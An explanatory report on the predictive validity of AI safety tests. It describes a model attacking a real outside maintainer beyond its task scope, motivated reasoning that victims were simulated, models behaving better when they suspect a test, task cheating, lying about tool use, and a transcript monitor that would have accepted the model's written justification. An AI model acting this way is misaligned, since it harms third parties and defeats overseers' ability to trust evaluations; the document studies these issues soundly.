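With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. The true rate at which it continues is therefore very probably above 88 per cent, so the clarifications cannot have had much effect. But when the researchers stopped and asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

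Other models showed the same mismatch less strongly, and its strength depended on what the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even when they said a real person would come to harm. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence about training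 is indirect.

AISI also tried adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from 25. AISI rightly stresses that this is 3 too many, but the drop was the largest effect in the replay, whereas sixteen facts about the victim had made no difference.

The replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected this was right. That makes the replay a weaker measure of how often Mythos 5 would attack in the real world, but it doesn't explain the original incident, in which the internet and the maintainer were both real.

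### Why the two results are compatible

One experiment found a large effect and the other found none, but these results don't contradict each other because the two teams varied different things. OpenAI changed what the model was told about the purpose of the test, while AISI changed what it was told about the target. They also used different models and scored different things. OpenAI counted correct decisions when a model met a warning or restriction, and AISI counted attacks that a model had already begun.

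Perhaps both findings arise because these models adjust readily to what they take the assignment to be, and much less to facts about who might get hurt. GPT-6.1 Sol's score changed when the stated aim of the test changed. Mythos 5 did not respond to the facts about the maintainer but mostly complied with a direct prohibition, which is a statement about the assignment. Researchers could test this guess fairly easily by rerunning the replay and telling Mythos 5 that the exercise checks whether it stays within scope. If the attack rate fell sharply, the two findings would be instances of the same effect.

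### Two kinds of suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its chain of thought for not doing so in the other runs.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
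|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
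| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it found no workable way to do so. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attack. Opus 4.8's 8 per cent may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached a length limit before they were due to end.

Two kinds of suspicion can distort these figures in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back, so the test may exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its figure of 32 per cent is hard to interpret. The test may instead understate the danger if a model suspects that its alignment is being tested, because it then has a reason to behave well. The newer Claude models voiced this second suspicion much more often than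 Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said it was a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time, although the question itself may have suggested that answer.

The fall in attacks from 60 per cent to almost nothing in later Claude models could therefore reflect better training, better detection of tests, or both. AISI does not confidently attribute it to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. The published figures support AISI's caution, because test awareness rose as attacks fell and the test does not separate the effect of awareness from that of training.

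AISI advises against discounting an attack because the model's output described the situation as a simulation. The incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5's output included the same claim about a real person. OpenAI also found such statements in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where models were doing real work.

A more direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, take real conversations with personal details removed, keep the earlier turns unchanged, and have the new model write the next reply. Models suspect a test about as often in these replays as in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. Long tasks that use many tools are harder to reproduce this way than chats.

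### Planting a fault to see whether a test finds it

When a test finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be sound or the test may have missed a fault. Nobody has a list of a real model's hidden faults to check the result against, so researchers train a model to have a particular fault, confirm that it is there, and give the model to testers who do not know what the fault is. Ideally the testers also get a sound model, because a test that flags every model would catch every planted fault. The two results to report are the share of faults found and the share of false alarms.

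Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise like this in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are AI systems that score answers during training. The researchers invented the reward models' supposed preferences, one of which was for chocolate in recipes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

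Three of the four teams found the fault, but with so few teams the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, and all four were looking for the same fault. It is more instructive that the three successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Running a benchmark also involves only sending messages, which is all most outsiders can do.

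A developer can use a test's detection rate to work out how much reassurance a clean result gives. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault, and the test catches 75 per cent of such faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is (0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 3 per cent. If the test catches only 30 per cent of faults, the chance is still nearly 8 per cent, little lower than before the test.

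### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The objection is that the 75 per cent rate comes from planted faults, while the calculation needs the rate for real ones. Planting a fault takes special training data, and testers with access to that data may find the fault there. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of. A fault that arises by accident may be spread across a model's behaviour and appear only in rare situations. If the developer has been training the model against its own tests, the remaining faults are the ones those tests miss.

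If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, the detection rate is an upper limit for real faults and shouldn't be read as an estimate. The exercise can still show that a test is inadequate, because a test that misses half the planted faults has failed whatever the real ones are like. Researchers can also make the exercise harder by training the model to conceal its fault, planting the fault in several different ways, or withholding the training data from the testers.

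A better reply is to check tests against faults that nobody planted, and Mythos 5 now provides one. Its readiness to attack outsiders arose from ordinary training, and AISI has documented it in detail, so anyone with a test for this kind of behaviour can run it on Mythos 5 and see whether the test detects it. AISI's own 100 scenarios pass this check, since they detected the behaviour in 60 per cent of runs, but AISI designed them after the incident and knew what to look for.

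Mythos 5 had been involved in a similar incident during one of Anthropic's own tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that the monitor it uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because it would have accepted the justification the model had written down.

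## Comparisons of test results with events outside the test

A single event like Mythos 5's attack can show that a test misses a danger, but not how well the test's scores predict behaviour. To find that out, researchers need to compare several models' scores with a separate record of what those models did in use. Such a comparison provides evidence of predictive validity. This evidence matters more to a safety claim than any other kind, but very little of it exists.

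The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. In one study it gives as an example, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

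Neither study quite measures predictive validity. The warmth study shows that common benchmarks missed a large change in behaviour, but the researchers found the errors by testing the models, so a better benchmark could have found them too. Some bad answers are to be expected among the 300,000 in the medical study, and the Safety Report does not give the proportion. It would be more useful to know whether the models with higher scores gave fewer unsafe answers.

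### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from biology. Developers worry that a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon, and they have mostly tested for this with written questions. In one of the best-known sets, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), test-takers read about an experiment, often with an image, and say what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, Luca Righetti reports in a post for METR (2026). That result did not show whether a novice with o3 could do the work in a laboratory.

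Righetti and others tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The target virus is not known to cause disease. Staff gave participants goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

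The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
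| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hong and colleagues chose the analysis in the last row after seeing how few people had finished. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. So the models probably helped somewhat, but there is no sign that they helped novices to finish.

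The result for the core tasks is very uncertain, and is compatible with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

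Experts had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median predictions were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. The trial clearly shows that 27 per cent was too high, but it does not rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two figures, which lies within the trial's interval.

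### What the trial implies for the written tests

This trial does not show whether VCT scores predict danger. Participants could use any of the models and switch between them, so the trial did not compare high-scoring models with low-scoring ones. Its single data point is that a group of high-scoring models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, and a correlation cannot be calculated from one data point.

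It does show that a high score is weak evidence for the broad claim that a model lets novices do laboratory work. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Many VCT questions include an image, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. A test could measure a model's knowledge of virology accurately without capturing any of these factors. Writing about another kind of test in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis similarly points out that finding errors someone has added to a published protocol is not direct evidence of being able to help a person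 whose experiment has failed.

How much AI helps also depends on the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those tasks are much more like a written test than growing cells is. Scores seem to be less informative about outcomes that are less like the test.

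Righetti explains that companies could once use low scores on these tests to help rule out danger, because their models did worse than experts. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide anyone through the work either, and nothing in the trial contradicts that. But the leading models now beat the experts, so companies can no longer use the tests this way.

The trial is an imperfect guide to real attacks. Participants had a stocked laboratory and unfiltered models, which a real novice might lack. But they had only eight weeks to work, and a determined attacker could take longer. They also had only four hours of training in using AI. Righetti thinks such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world and should not be the only basis for judging risk.

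Models have also improved since the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 57 per cent on the VCT, compared with 22 per cent for experts. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that scored higher on the VCT than any other model it had tried. The leading models match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which consists of biology tasks that also require software skills. Its developers had an older model, o4-mini, write and run a protocol on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Such a robot removes some of the manual work that novices found hard. The trial's null result therefore applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and it would be a mistake to cite it as reassurance about current models.

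Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether models that score higher on the written tests also give people more help. Righetti proposes doing so about twice a year and using the results to validate those tests, which developers can run on every model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT, and took four people more than a year. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. A trial would also need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, unless it used an outcome that more people reach, such as the number of steps completed.

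### From refusal rates to exposure

How often users see harmful answers depends on how often people ask for them as well as on how often the model refuses. Yu and colleagues propose combining the two:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates are for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and come from AIR-Bench. Prevalence, the share of real messages that fall into a category of harm, comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT.

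| Category | Requests refused | Share of real messages | Expected harmful answers per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix. The table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content. Applying the formula to that table gives 150 and 900 per 100,000 instead of 120 and 1,150.

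The model's failure rate is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but the expected number of harmful answers is about a thousand times as high because people bring up sexual content far more often. A developer could use these expected numbers to decide which failures to fix first, provided it also considers severity, which the formula leaves out, since one bad answer about suicide may matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

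The calculation assumes that real messages in a category resemble the benchmark's prompts. If most people who mention self-harm want support, few of their messages are requests that a model should refuse, and the estimate is too high. WildChat's users also shared their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, so they may not be typical. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and do not present their results as precise estimates of risk.

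A model's estimated burden of harm also depends on how many people use it, so it doesn't measure safety alone. In their demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden of potential harm in scenarios about suicide attempts was 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Yet both models fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5 per cent of the time. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that ChatGPT has 59 per cent of these users and Claude 3 per cent. The total burden would be useful to a health ministry, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the rate of substandard answers. The estimated burden is a prediction, and nobody has yet compared it with real conversations.

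### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has made such a comparison for its own models, using the replayed conversations from *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* as a simulation of real use. Another model, the grader, counts the bad replies in the simulation to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the new model is in use, the same grader counts the bad replies in its real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows seven of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

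| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The researchers correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but they underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold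 without those differences.

On average, the simulation was no more accurate than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The study also compared a more conventional safety test with behaviour in use. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers checked whether these results moved in the same direction as the rates in real use, for nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. They did in 16 of 27 cases, not much better than guessing, compared with 20 for the simulation. Among the 13 largest changes, the prompts gave the right direction for 7 and the simulation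 for 12. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed a single prompt. The test was saturated there and could not register any change, although the real rates, which were tiny, rose or fell several-fold.

This is some of the most direct evidence on the predictive validity of a safety test, but it has limitations. OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts after release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors that had favoured their method. The simulation's estimates of the rates were still more accurate than those based on challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers no longer call that result confirmatory. The same grader was also used for both the forecast and the outcome, so if it misses a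 kind of harm, it does so in both, and the forecast looks accurate. The study predicts how many replies the grader will flag, and nobody has shown how that number relates to people coming to harm.

Outsiders can do a weaker version of this. Companies usually can't share users' conversations for privacy reasons, as OpenAI notes, so its researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 64 per cent of the time. The public version is useful for a rough check, and anyone can try it on other companies' models, but OpenAI has tested its accuracy only on OpenAI models.

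### Failures too rare to observe

Forecasts like these work for misbehaviour that turns up in a sample. The harms that worry governments most, such as help with a biological weapon, may be so rare that a test never triggers them. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95 per cent confidence:

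p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

A chatbot that gives no harmful answers in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. If it receives a million such requests a year, it could give up to about 3,000 harmful answers. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

Even these figures hold only if the prompts are a random sample of real requests and the scorer catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit after 1,000 trials doubles to 0.6 per cent. OpenAI's researchers allowed for missed cases when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Finding none therefore ruled out only problems that occur more often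 than about once in 35,000 replies. The same sample would have ruled out anything more common than about one in 230,000 if the audit never missed a case and was looking for a single kind of problem.

Testers can set a tighter limit on the failure rate by concentrating on conversations where a failure is most likely. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous pathogens. If testers ran 1,000 of these conversations and found no failures, that would limit the failure rate among them to 0.3 per cent, and so limit failures of this kind to about three per million conversations overall. This works only if the testers know how common such conversations are and have guessed correctly where the failures will occur. Calculator hacking, for example, arose in ordinary requests involving some arithmetic, where few people would have thought to look.

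## What developers publish about their safety tests

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it has access to the conversations. Everyone else has to rely on what developers publish, mainly in system cards, the documents that report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Some run to hundreds of pages, but readers can seldom use them to compare the safety of two companies' models.

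### Nine public benchmarks and seven models

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, has two tables covering the same seven models. One shows which of nine well-known capability benchmarks each developer had reported results for, and the other shows the same for nine benchmarks of safety and "responsible AI", including BBQ, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WMDP.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety and responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
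|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and 5 of 63 possible safety results. The five safety results are of little use for comparing companies. GPT-5.2's only one is on StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. The other four are for Claude and Mistral. At most one of the nine safety benchmarks has results from two developers, and none from three.

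An empty cell means that the Index found no published result, though the developer may still have run the test. Stanford HAI points out that the leading companies test their models internally but rarely report the results on a common set of benchmarks. The Index compiled both tables itself, and the accompanying text doesn't explain which documents it searched or when it stopped, so it may have missed a result in an appendix or a blog post. Grok 4.1 has no results in either table, which suggests that its developer, xAI, published few benchmark results of any kind.

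The table also depends on which benchmarks it covers. One of the nine, MakeMePay, comes from OpenAI's public collection of tests, and rivals may see little reason to use it. If a developer reported results on AgentHarm or AILuminate, the table would not include them. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but only one of the nine benchmarks, BBQ, has its own heading in the contents list. The table is therefore good evidence that safety results are hard to compare, but not of how much testing companies do.

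These gaps exist partly because some aspects of safety depend on the setting. Stanford HAI notes that a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. This doesn't explain the gaps for refusals and jailbreaks, which developers could test in much the same way on any chatbot. Developers also face less outside pressure on safety, because the best-known independent leaderboards mostly rank models on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

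### A transparency score and a survey of outside testing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another Stanford project, scores developers out of 100, with a point for each type of information they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used revised criteria and included some companies for the first time, so its average is not directly comparable with earlier ones. The index also covers much more than safety tests. Stanford HAI finds the largest gaps in disclosure about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, and a developer could lose many points on these without publishing any less about its safety tests.

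For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined how eight companies use outside testers. It used company documents and a survey of the companies, and compared its findings with the rules on outside evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Control over publication |
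|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Not stated | Testers may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and SecureBio | 2 to 3 weeks | Testers may publish freely on the released model, but need approval for work done before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | 3 to 5 weeks | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
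| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than 5 weeks | Testers may publish after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under China's industry ministry | Not stated | Testers may publish freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No mention of any | – | – |

Everything the institute reports about xAI and Z.ai comes from their survey answers. Without the survey, the institute would have had nothing to report for five of the eight companies, and that gap would have reflected what they publish as much as what they test. Survey answers are harder to check than documents. For example, xAI says it commissioned outside tests but doesn't name the testers, so nobody can check with them.

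The timing of a test can matter as much as who runs it. OpenAI had already deployed GPT-5 widely inside the company when the outside tests ended. The results could still inform the public release, but not the earlier decision to let staff use the model. The indicator records arrangements like these but does not measure the quality of the tests, and an outside tester with five weeks of access can still use a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

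### What Anthropic's recent cards contain

Both comparisons describe models from 2025. Anthropic had the most safety results in the Stanford table, so its newer cards are probably a favourable example of current practice.

In the September card, the chapters on harmlessness and on agents have 16 headings for separate tests. One is BBQ, and Anthropic describes another, on instructions hidden in material an agent reads, as external. The other 14 are descriptions, such as "Child safety evaluations" and "Malicious use of Claude Code", which suggests that most of these tests are Anthropic's own. Elsewhere the card includes some published safety tests, such as MASK, which measures honesty under pressure. The capabilities chapter names about 30 benchmarks, so the card shows the same contrast between capability and safety as Stanford's tables.

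Anthropic says it ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. A company can run both tests it built and public benchmarks in-house. Outsiders can check a result by rerunning a public benchmark, but they can't rerun a test that only the company has.

The card includes unfavourable results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. Anthropic gives error bars for at least some results and uses them to say that a small fall in factual accuracy could be due to chance.

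Anthropic's thresholds are harder to interpret. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, and the company deserves credit for publishing the score. But the use of simulated people is an equally good reason to doubt a low score. If a company sets aside high scores for such reasons and accepts low ones, no score can count as crossing the threshold.

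Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. The accompanying card reports an exercise in which teams of experts worked on biological and chemical problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

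Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have changed that conclusion. The threshold concerns whether a model can functionally replace rare expert talent, and a reader can't judge that from 15 working days or 3 out of 10. The 15 days are also a guess about what people would have done without the model, and the laboratory trial with novices showed how far off experts can be about such things.

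### Checking one sentence from a card

In the summary of the September card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 is "an improvement over Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5" in overall misaligned behaviour on its automated behavioural audit. The table shows what a reader would need to check this claim and what the summary provides.

| What a reader needs | In the summary | Not in the summary |
|---|---|---|
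| Size of the improvement | Its direction, and that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 | The scores, the number of runs and the error bars |
| What "overall" combines | Some of the parts, such as fewer false claims of having finished a task | How the parts are weighted |
| Scenarios and scorer | The name of the audit | The scenarios, the judging model, its rubric and its agreement with people |
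| The same test for each model | Nothing | Whether the older models faced the same scenarios and judge |
| Effect of evaluation awareness | Nothing | How often each model recognised the audit, and what it then did differently |
| Behaviour in real use | Mythos 5.1 got round safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies inside the company | The same figure for Mythos 5 |

After the summary table, the card describes the audit over about 18 pages, including a section on the audit's potential blind spots. But most readers couldn't repeat the audit even if they had the scenarios and the judge, because only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1.

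The fourth row can make a large difference. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 94 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64 per cent for Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders. If Anthropic regraded the older model's answers in the same way, the 30-point gap is a real difference between the models on that test. Otherwise, some or all of the gap comes from the change of graders.

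Evaluation awareness is the most serious problem for the claim about Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 may have done better than Mythos 5 partly because it is better at recognising an audit, and this may also partly explain its lower attack rate in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios.

For the November card, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026). But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the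 model's behaviour.

The rise from 35 to 43 per cent could by itself make the newer model look safer. Suppose both models would misbehave in 10 per cent of audits if they never suspected a test, and that awareness always prevents misbehaviour in the transcripts where it affects a choice. Mythos 5.1 would then misbehave in 6.5 per cent of audits (10 × 0.65) and Mythos 5.2 in 5.7 per cent (10 × 0.57), an apparent improvement of about an eighth with no other change. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory, paraphrases Anthropic as saying that the model did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures. Readers would need to know how much of that result is due to the model's awareness of being tested.

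Outsiders have begun to measure the effect. Within two days of the release, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) added a sentence to a task on which models are tempted to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, Anthropic could run the same comparison on its own audit scenarios and publish both rates.

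In the same summary in the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company evidently didn't think the improved audit score outweighed those incidents, which suggests that a better score may carry little weight.

### Why developers prefer their own tests

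Public benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview answered every ambiguous question in BBQ correctly, according to *Section 8*, so those questions can no longer show improvement in later Claude models.

Answers to public tests also leak, and encrypting them is no longer enough to prevent this. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted answers to BrowseComp. An appendix to the September card contains a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, presumably to stop the model from finding answers while searching the web.

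Some test questions are too dangerous to publish, such as those about growing pathogens. Developers also need to test things that no public benchmark covers, such as their own products and usage policies. Attackers' methods change too, so an old test may miss current attacks. Anthropic relied partly on a new benchmark when it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in agentic safety, especially in resisting prompt injections.

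These are good reasons to build internal tests, but they justify only some of the secrecy. Publishing pathogen questions is dangerous, but that is no reason to withhold a test on disordered eating. A developer can keep prompts private to prevent leaks and still publish how many there are, how often the judge agrees with people, and how wide the error bars are. Internal tests also become less useful over time, as Anthropic's influence-campaign test did.

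The shortage of comparable safety results mainly hurts people choosing between companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models, which is useful to an existing customer but doesn't help anyone compare Claude with Gemini. For other developers' models, the model's card mostly takes figures from their published results or from public leaderboards. This works for capability benchmarks that everyone reports, but a company that wanted to include its rivals' safety results would find very few.

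Filling in Stanford's table would help a little. Developers could run StrongREJECT on every new model at little expense, and a shared test gives outsiders a result they can try to reproduce. But public safety benchmarks often give conflicting results, and changing the scorer can change those results a lot, so a full table could make weak comparisons look more reliable than they are. Developers would do better to report a few public benchmarks as a common reference and describe their internal tests well enough for readers to judge them.

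Developers already share more with selected outsiders than with the public. For its assessment of whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, far more than appear in the card's table of contents, along with answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

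## Outside assessments of developers' safety claims

Groups like METR can check a developer's safety claim even where no agreed test exists. They read the developer's argument, look at evidence the public can't see, and judge whether it supports the argument. Such a review doesn't certify that a model is safe. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in 2025, described the science as too young for certification.

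How much outsiders can learn depends on their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

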